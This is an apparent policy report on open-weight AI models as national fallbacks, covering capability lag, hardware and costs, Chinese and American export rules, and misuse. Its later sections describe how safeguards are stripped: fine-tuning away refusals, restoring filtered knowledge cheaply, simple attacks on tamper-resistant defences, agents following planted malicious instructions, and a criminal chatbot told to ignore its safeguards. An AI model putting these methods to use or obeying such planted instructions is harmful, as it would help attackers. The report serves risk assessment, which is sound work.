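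By November the security teams that lost Mythos 5 in June could have downloaded a substitute, at least for testing network defences. The ranges did not test writing new attack code, the skill Moonshot had deliberately reduced. They also had no human defenders or cloud services, so a good result does not mean either model could break into a well-guarded bank.

The gap in biology has been measured much less thoroughly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites the nonprofit SaferAI, which judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other fields.

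### An old fallback and a short warning

A lag of six months means that a fallback is about as capable as the best closed model of six months ago. It also suggests that attackers will be able to download today's best closed abilities in about six months, but this is a forecast and can fail even if the lag was measured correctly. AISI made this point in July, when it declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December, an open model had repeated that jump on the new ranges.

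AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act first, but they can lose that access. The June order took Mythos 5 away from its users for at least two weeks of the nearly five months before comparable weights were public. According to Faisal, AISI expects the abilities of today's best closed models, which include breaking into the hardest of the three ranges, to reach open weights during 2027.

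The holder of a fallback has a different problem, because a downloaded model stays the same while others improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. A lag of m months then gives the leading model an advantage of:

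advantage = 2^(m ÷ 3.6)

With a six-month lag, the leader can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as the fallback can, so if the leader can handle 27-hour tasks, the fallback can handle tasks of about eight and a half hours. If a government downloads that fallback and doesn't update it for a year, it can still do eight-and-a-half-hour tasks, but the leader can now handle tasks of about 270 hours. The fallback is then 18 months behind, which is exactly five doublings, or a factor of 32.

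| Lag at download | Leader's advantage at download | Leader's advantage after a year without renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 22 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 39 times |

Replacing the fallback model often helps more than starting with a newer one. Starting three months behind instead of six reduces the advantage after a year from 32 to 18. Replacing the fallback every six months with a model that is again six months behind keeps the advantage at 10 or below.

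The example assumes that progress continues at the same pace for a year. If the doubling time were seven months, an 18-month lag would be a factor of only 6 in task length. The example also applies lags from general and cyber tests to METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, and assumes that nobody improves the fallback after downloading it. A model that can handle tasks 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as useful, especially for routine work such as translating letters.

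Criminals can also switch to newer models. If the government doesn't update its fallback model for a year, and the best open-weight model is still six months behind the leader, anyone can download a model that handles tasks ten times as long as the fallback can.

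## What it takes to run downloaded weights, and who will keep publishing them

A government that replaces its fallback model every six months needs computers that can run each replacement and developers who keep publishing new models. The strongest open-weight models are now too large for an ordinary office server. Most come from China, whose government proposed in October 2026 to make companies seek licences for future releases.

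### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with most of its 2.8 trillion weights stored at only 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights should take up:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

The chips that run AI models, called accelerators, have their own fast memory. Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes, so a standard machine with eight of them has 1,536. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on that machine. Hyperstack (2026), a company that rents out accelerators, measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes, more than the 1,400 it should take up on paper.

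Part of the difference comes from the storage format, in which every 32 weights share an extra 8-bit number that sets their scale. This adds a quarter of a bit per weight, or about 88 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists several parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision, including the layers that relate each word to earlier ones, and these account for the rest.

All the weights have to be in memory because the model uses only a few of them for each token and may use different ones for the next. According to the *Kimi K3* model card on Hugging Face, each token passes through 104 billion weights, less than 4 per cent of the total. The model chooses 16 of 896 groups of weights, called experts, for each token.

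The machine also needs working memory for the text that the model has already read. The table subtracts the 1,561 gigabytes of weights from the memory of four sets of chips:

| Chips | Total memory | Left after loading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B200 | 1,536 GB | None (25 GB short) |
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |
| 16 Nvidia B200 | 3,072 GB | 1,511 GB |
| 32 Nvidia H100 | 2,560 GB | 999 GB |

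vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives eight B300 chips or sixteen B200s as the minimum for running Kimi K3 on vLLM, a free program for running models, and warns that the model "can barely fit" on eight B300s. Hyperstack got it working on 32 H100s, an older chip that vLLM's instructions leave out, for $64 an hour. That was a single run by a company that rents out H100s, but it suggests that countries with older chips could still run the model.

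SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators. The smaller sets can run the model, but they have little working memory for serving many people at once. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 64 billion weights at 4 bits each, so Gladstein's dissident has to use a model less than a fortieth of Kimi K3's size.

### From one ministry to a whole country

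SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports tests in which each B300 chip handled 6,083 tokens a second while every user received 50 a second, faster than most people read. The 6,083 figure includes both input and output tokens. SemiAnalysis puts the rent for one chip at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour.

Suppose a ministry has 10,000 staff, and each uses a million tokens in an eight-hour day. That is plausible for people who give the model long tasks, because the model processes much of its earlier work again at each step. The ministry would need to process about 347,000 tokens a second, which takes 57 chips, or eight machines with eight chips each. Renting all 64 chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $1.7 million a year.

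| Users | Tokens per person per day | B300 chips | Yearly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry with 10,000 staff | 1 million | 64 | $1.7 million |
| 1 million public employees | 1 million | About 5,700 | $150 million |
| 50 million residents | 100,000 | About 28,500 | $750 million |

The figure for public employees falls within Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for government and critical services. All three assume steady demand through the working day. If demand doubled at the busiest hour, the government would need twice as many chips or have to accept slower answers. The results are only a rough guide because the tests used programming tasks and the web page reporting them lists an impossible best time of 0.0 milliseconds per token.

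A fallback costs more per answer than a busy commercial service because it may sit idle for most of the year. SemiAnalysis calculates that chips costing $3 an hour produce a million tokens for $0.14 when in constant use. A fallback used 5 per cent of the time would cost twenty times as much, or $2.80. Governments can reduce the waste by using the machines for everyday work, which also shows them whether the fallback works.

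These costs hinder misusers less. A ministry must have its chips ready before a cutoff, while a criminal can rent eight B300s for an afternoon for about $100. The largest models are too big for most private computers, but that does little to stop a gang that can find a company willing to rent to it.

### What still comes from abroad

Renting from an American cloud company would leave a foreign government exposed to the same kind of order that cut off Fable 5. Buying the machines removes that risk, but the chips come from American designers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to outside operators' data centres in countries under American arms embargoes, and required licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A country affected by such a rule might be unable to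 replace its chips or buy more for a larger model.

Chinese chips offer a partial way around this. The setup instructions in vLLM's *Kimi K3* link to a version of the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, though a country that used those chips would depend less on the US government and more on China's.

Electricity is a smaller obstacle for government use. Nvidia rates an eight-chip B300 machine at about 14 kilowatts, so the 5,700 chips needed to serve a million public employees would draw about 10 megawatts before cooling. That is the load of a modest data centre, which would need a grid connection and backup generators to work in a crisis.

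The weights are also useless without the right software. At its release, Kimi K3 needed a special build of vLLM, which relied on unfinished versions of other programs. On Nvidia chips, it also needs a recent driver. A government that saved only the weights might be unable to start the model during a cutoff, so it should save a complete working set of software with them.

That software keeps changing. As of September, vLLM's developers were still adding improvements for AMD's chips, and they warn in their instructions that one combination of settings on those chips can "corrupt output without an error". A ministry that never updates keeps such faults, along with any security holes that attackers have since learned about. If it updates straight from the internet, it depends on foreign programmers and may install a new fault. Testing each update on a spare machine first is safer, but it takes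 staff, and keeping one engineer on duty around the clock requires about five people.

Much of the help with running downloaded weights comes from people no government employs. Moonshot published a fast program for one of Kimi K3's calculations, an independent programmer improved it for H100 chips, and vLLM's team checked the changes within a day. This arrangement is hard for any one country to shut down, but it doesn't give a ministry on-call support when its own system fails.

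### What people who run their own models gain and lack

The best evidence about everyday use comes from hobbyists and professionals on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected more than 52,000 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and closely read 134 popular discussions.

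Forum members valued reliability, privacy and control. Some had turned to open models because online services kept changing, a mild form of the problem a fallback is meant to solve. They also wanted to experiment and to avoid refusals they considered censorship.

Their main complaints were a steep learning curve, tools that did not work well together, and the better performance of closed models. Lee and colleagues list languages other than English among the areas where closed models were ahead. That gap matters more to a ministry in Athens or Hanoi than to most of the forum's users, and it would not show up in a general test score.

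These are enthusiasts who chose to solve such problems, so they probably cope better than a typical office would. The researchers also left out threads about particular home computers and operating-system faults, so we can't tell from the study how much time people lose to them. Lee and colleagues advise developers to make new models work with the community's tools on the first day. Moonshot and vLLM did this for Kimi K3, but the result still took a good deal of expertise to use.

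### Who publishes the strongest models

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.AI's GLM, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. Outside China, the French company Mistral publishes Large 4, Amazon publishes Ergo and the American start-up Thinking Machines publishes Inkling.

A government that refuses Chinese weights has to use less capable open models. Given how far each model lagged the best closed model on release day, and METR's estimated pace of progress, the best closed model could handle tasks about three times as long as Ergo could, but only one and a half times as long as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro could.

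Companies publish weights for commercial reasons that may not last. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Now that Moonshot is well known and may sell shares to the public, it has more reason to charge for its models. Alibaba has already tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud.

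Kimi K3's licence is a compromise between publishing and charging. A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it offers the model as an online service and has more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve months, counting affiliates (quoted in Willison, 2026). A ministry that runs the model for its own staff should not need an agreement. But if it relies on a large national cloud company, Moonshot could refuse to sign or renew that company's agreement, which would give Moonshot back some of the control it gave up by publishing the weights.

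The supply of new models also depends on training chips and on what Chinese developers can learn from American models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November 2026 that the US government and American AI companies were closing off methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes new measures by Anthropic to stop rivals from collecting Claude's answers on an industrial scale. If these limits work, Chinese companies may still publish their models, but those models would probably fall further behind American ones.

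### Whether users can trust Chinese weights

Running a model privately doesn't prove that it is honest or secure. Kimi K3's weight files contain only numbers, but vLLM's standard command for starting the model also lets the machine run code supplied with it. A careful user would read that code first and keep the machine off the internet.

Faults in the weights are harder to find. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. CAISI has an interest in showing that American models are better, but anyone with the weights can repeat such tests.

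The American security company CrowdStrike reported its tests of DeepSeek-R1's published weights in November 2025. The model wrote code with serious security flaws for 19 per cent of requests with no political content. When the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. A user could easily miss the difference, because the programming task was otherwise the same.

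These findings do not show a plan to sabotage foreign users, though the flawed code is insecure whether or not anyone intended it. The political slant is partly deliberate, since Chinese rules require AI services to follow official values. The weak resistance to planted instructions could mean that DeepSeek did less safety training than its American rivals. CrowdStrike suggested that the flawed code might be an accidental result of training on political topics, which taught the model to associate certain words with bad behaviour.

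Such tests also cannot rule out a hidden backdoor in Chinese, American or European models. Later Chinese models may behave differently from those of 2025. For sensitive work, a government could have a model from another country check code written by the first, because two developers are less likely to have introduced the same flaw.

### China's draft export list

By the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on Chinese companies' models, both closed and open, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank.

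On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list that would add 40 technologies to those China bans or restricts from export, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the terms from the ministries' documents. A model would be restricted, meaning that its developer needs a licence to export it, if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it.
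- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on widely used public tests at the time of export.

A new model of Kimi K3's size would easily exceed the second threshold. The third condition could apply to a much smaller model if it were good enough, so the releases most useful as a fallback are also the most likely to need a licence. A developer could avoid the third condition by waiting until ten better models had appeared, but users would then get an older model.

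The draft would ban some exports completely. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, these include models trained on key sensitive national data and AI agents that serve defence or core government work.

The draft exempts online services from licensing, which is almost the reverse of what a country seeking insurance would want. The commerce ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own, AsiaOne reports. The exemption fits that aim, because developers can still block people who misuse their online services.

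The exemption for technology that is already public covers Kimi K3 but not new open-weight releases. The ministry lists new releases among the cases that may receive automatic licences, so licensing would be quick as long as officials keep approving them. But the developer would have to tell the government before each release, and officials could later end automatic approval without building a new system.

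One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list. A week later the Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release of some of its models. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the requirement did not halt leading releases.

The public consultation closed on 15 November. No final list appears to have followed by early December, so registration is the only requirement in force. The ministry describes the revision as routine and says most AI technologies will remain free to export.

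### American proposals to limit Chinese models

American officials have considered limiting who may use Chinese models. In 2025 the Trump administration considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which restricts trade with named companies.

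In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to that list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Kimi K3's debut in July revived the idea. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described signs that the administration might ban the leading Chinese models, although many American companies already used them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) listed regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings as the milder options.

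Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out that a ban would be hard to enforce against companies that already had the files. It might also be hard to defend in court. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks downloading a model could count as an exempt transfer of information. Kimi K3's licence weakens that argument for large cloud companies, because a signed agreement with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, which the US government has clear powers to block.

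Senator Tom Cotton (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 29 July to express concern about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. But the White House's framework for testing new models, which it did not plan to publish, explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once released. Axios reported in August that officials were still negotiating separately over access to Chinese models and government purchases. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the administration had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over claims that they had copied American models, and Washington was relying more on purchasing bans and technical defences.

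### Which copies are out of both governments' reach

An American ban would mainly bind American companies. A ministry in Brazil could keep running Kimi K3 on its own machines, even if Hugging Face had to remove the model and American cloud companies had to stop offering it. The Chinese draft would not affect that copy either.

| What a country relies on | Could Washington interrupt it? | Could Beijing interrupt it? |
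|---|---|---|
| Published weights, saved with their software and run on its own machines | No, but it can block new chips | No |
| Kimi K3 on an American cloud | Yes | Possibly, through Moonshot's agreement with the host |
| The next leading Chinese open-weight model | It can slow development by limiting chips | Yes, by refusing a licence if the draft takes effect |
| The next American open-weight model | Possibly, by pressing the developer before release | No |
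| The next Mistral model | It can limit chips | No |

Mistral's future models are the least exposed to the two governments, but Mistral could fall further behind or decide to stop publishing. A country with its own computers and staff could then keep fine-tuning the last model it obtained and switch quickly when any developer published a better one.

Saving the weights on the day they are released is the cheapest part of running a downloaded model. Kimi K3's 1,561 gigabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive and take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. A government can therefore follow Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to keep its own copy before it can afford the chips to run the model.

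## Experiments on whether safeguards survive release

Criminals can store Kimi K3 on a hard drive just as governments can, and the only safeguards that come with the file are those the developer built into the model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how hard such safeguards are to remove. Others measured how much AI improves people's performance on the biological tasks that most worry governments.

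### Which safeguards come with the file

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer monitor or ban the people who use them, and users can easily switch off any filters released with the model, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out.

| Safeguard | How it works | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and bans | The developer watches for misuse and closes accounts | Gone |
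| Filters | Software blocks dangerous requests and answers | The user can switch them off |
| Refusal training | The model learns to turn down dangerous requests | Lasts until someone trains it away |
| Missing knowledge | The developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data | Lasts until someone supplies the material |
| Resistance to retraining | The developer makes dangerous skills slow to learn | Lasts until someone retrains the model for long enough |

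Refusal training is the easiest of the last three to remove. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could turn it into. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch.

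The team easily removed the model's refusals with some extra training that rewarded it for complying. Afterward, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking, using 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which covers models that could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

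In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Retraining hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from managing time poorly or giving up too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could take over any of the five simulated networks without hints.

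According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The team did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what they could already do. But it may also have underestimated how capable gpt-oss could become, because it used small training sets and basic software tools, and did not try retraining the model on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

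Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in their opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made the decision without outside oversight and judged the model against rivals that keep improving. Hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release. DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

OpenAI could justify the release even though the refusals were easy to remove, because the model was no more capable than o3 even without them. That argument would not work for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which in British tests matched Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued, and that developers would then need new safeguards.

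### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that never learned a dangerous fact cannot reveal it, even if someone removes its refusals. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used software to flag training documents that contained at least two terms connected with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In another version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

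The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. When those questions came without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the missing subject, and the filtering still limited what they learned after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, "circuit breaking", scrambles the model's processing of dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a hospital that adapted such a model to its own notes might remove the safeguard by accident.

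Filtering gave little protection when the researchers put a scientific summary containing the answer in the prompt, because the filtered models could use it much as the unfiltered one did. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search for the information may not need the model, although a novice might still want help understanding it. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use supplied text, but none of the defences withstood retraining and supplied text together.

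Filtering training data seems to work for precise scientific facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it does not reliably prevent general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Filtering out hacking knowledge might also make a model less useful to defenders, who need to understand the same weaknesses as attackers.

OpenAI roughly halved several kinds of biology-related data in the training set for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The remaining half may have been enough to teach the same facts.

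### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining is modest protection because that much retraining costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in computing time, assuming the attacker already has suitable text.

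Finding that text may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues put the cost of making their collection and its related tests at more than $200,000. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to build something similar. This could deter a lone novice, but a state weapons programme would already have the experts.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained models that predict the properties of proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities largely unchanged. Retraining on the missing proteins, most of which are freely available in public databases, restored performance on those tasks for less than $80, even in the largest model. The researchers measured performance on prediction tasks, so the result doesn't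 show how much the restored model would help anyone cause harm.

The cost of restoring a model rose with its size, from about $15 for one with 650 million weights to between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion. If the cost kept rising in proportion, restoring a model with a trillion weights would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. This is a long extrapolation from small models of a different kind. Even the higher figure, though, is under 3 per cent of the million dollars or more that OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend.

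A developer can also make the missing subject harder to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical documents and then, at regular intervals during training, used some of those documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about a billion weights, undoing this took over 20 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone. In their smallest model, it took only three times as much, so the method may work better as models grow.

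The attacker still needed only 2.1 million tokens of medical text, about 0.01 per cent of the model's training data. This doesn't mean that the method is weaker than O'Brien and colleagues' filtering, because Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting tokens once the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions.

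An attacker may be able to bypass a model's safeguards without retraining it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two simple attacks of this kind succeeded 16 to 97 per cent of the time against models with safeguards designed to resist retraining. Without these attacks, the safeguards had kept the success rate below 10 per cent.

### Models with removable parts

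With filtering, a developer must choose between a model with knowledge of virology and one without it, unless it pays to train both. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a cheaper way to get both, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The team, mostly from the company AE Studio but including two Anthropic researchers, added small modules to a model and trained each one mainly on one sensitive subject. Deleting a module removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject.

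The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run produced versions of the model that would have taken five runs with filtering, and these performed about as well as filtered models. The method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights.

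Deleting modules worked better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the data by subject, as might happen with a collection too large to check fully. After the deletion, the model had about as much knowledge of the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model has 60 per cent of the way through training. With filtering the figure was 85 per cent, because the unlabelled documents on those subjects were not filtered out.

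Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. A foreign ministry could then use the public version for translation and office work, while approved laboratories had access to the full version. But the public version would be a poor fallback for a security team, because it would lack the skills the team most needed.

The method has not yet been tested against a determined attacker. The researchers tried to restore the deleted subjects with about half a million tokens of text, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect more retraining to bring back part of the knowledge. They also have not tested whether the separation survives the further training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

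### Whether AI help makes novices more capable

These experiments all measure what a model knows or can do. To cause a biological disaster, a person would also have to do difficult laboratory work. Two trials published in February 2026 reached quite different results when they compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology tasks that can be done on a computer, such as answering questions about virology and writing biological software. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, and on some tests novices with AI did better than experts. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, which showed no clear difference between novices with AI and those without it. The trial compared AI with no AI, so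 it does not show how much open weights add to what closed models already provide.

The research group Active Site ran the other trial in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the work. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks:

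| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a real effect on the main measure. When the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made people less successful. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

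The models performed far better on written tests. METR (2026) notes that o3, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, had beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But when the novices asked for help with a harder task that required detailed genetic designs, the models frequently gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, probably because much of the work depended on seeing how to handle the equipment.

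Participants in this trial used leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Hong and colleagues blocked other companies' models, and the trial did not test the leading open-weight models. It still gives a rough idea of what people could do with an open-weight model of the same ability, because the three developers' safety filters were off. Open-weight models of that ability are now available. Since they lag the leading closed models by only a few months, the best open-weight models of late 2026 are probably more capable than anything the participants used in the summer of 2025.

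A larger effect in a trial would increase the danger by a smaller proportion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. Their estimate is a judgement, but it is reasonable to expect a smaller increase because an attacker also needs materials, a way to spread the disease and a way to avoid arrest.

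### What tests leave out about motivated attackers

Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates. They worked alone in four-hour sessions and could not ask anyone for advice. A real attacker might have years to work, some training in biology, and colleagues who could correct the model's mistakes. A trained attacker could gain more from AI than a novice, because they would know what to ask and notice wrong answers, or less, because they would already know much of what the model would tell them.

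Developers often don't specify what kind of attacker they are testing against. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that they state beforehand the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A safeguard that costs $20,000 to remove might stop a student but not a criminal company. Without such a description, readers cannot tell which of these attackers a passing result applies to.

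Even a well-described test covers only the attacks the testers thought of. If they fail to remove a safeguard, someone with a better method may still succeed. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". This limitation matters more for open weights than for an online service, because attackers can keep trying new methods on the same published model for years.

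Tests can also exaggerate what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level hacking challenges at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts in private on a copy of some software, but could hardly do so on a live network.

### Whether a highly capable model could be published safely

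None of these safeguards would yet make it safe to publish a model with highly dangerous abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which shares several authors with the filtering experiments, states that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can therefore only try to make retraining too expensive or difficult for most attackers. The measured computing costs are still far too low to deter most attackers, and the larger costs of finding data and expertise vary greatly by subject.

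Filtering training data would still be useful in a narrow field where the necessary data is scarce, because people who could not rebuild the missing knowledge themselves would not get it from the model. It would be much less useful if an attacker could download the data or copy it into a prompt. Filtering also has to happen before or during the main training, so a developer that discovers a danger in a finished model may have to train a new one.

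Publishing a model is safer if it stays below a dangerous level of ability even after a serious attempt to retrain it, as OpenAI tried to show for gpt-oss. This limits how useful open weights can be as a fallback in fields such as hacking, where defenders want the same abilities that make publication dangerous. Moonshot tried to get around this limit by reducing Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write attack code before publishing the model. If Moonshot did this after the main training, the experiments suggest that a skilled team could restore much of that ability for a tiny fraction of the cost of building the model.

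## What has been seen in use: attackers, defenders and autonomous agents

Some criminals and state hackers use open-weight models, as we would expect given how easily the safeguards can be removed. But in most public cases from 2025 and 2026, it is unclear how much the attackers gained from having the weights. Closed models carried out the best-documented attack of the period during a test at OpenAI, and the victim used an open-weight model to investigate it.

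### Recorded misuse of open-weight models

The harm most clearly tied to open weights is AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. When someone runs such a generator on a home computer, no provider can block or report the requests.

The cases involving language models are less clear. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malicious software that hackers had emailed to government officials. It used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5-Coder to write commands that searched the victim's computer and copied documents. But the hackers used the model through Hugging Face's online service rather than running it themselves, so Hugging Face could block the software's requests as any closed provider could. An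 ordinary script could have run the same searches, so the model probably added little.

The same year, the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots offered to criminals under the name WormGPT. Both would write fraudulent emails and code for stealing passwords. One appeared to use Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other used xAI's Grok through its online service, with instructions to ignore its safeguards. Criminals could therefore get much the same help from either kind of model, but of the two developers, only xAI could cut off their access.

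Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop advanced malware. The increase may have other causes too, such as more staff. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also runs an online service, so the hackers may not have needed the weights to use its models.

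In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, that used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own laboratory prototype.

### What closed developers have reported

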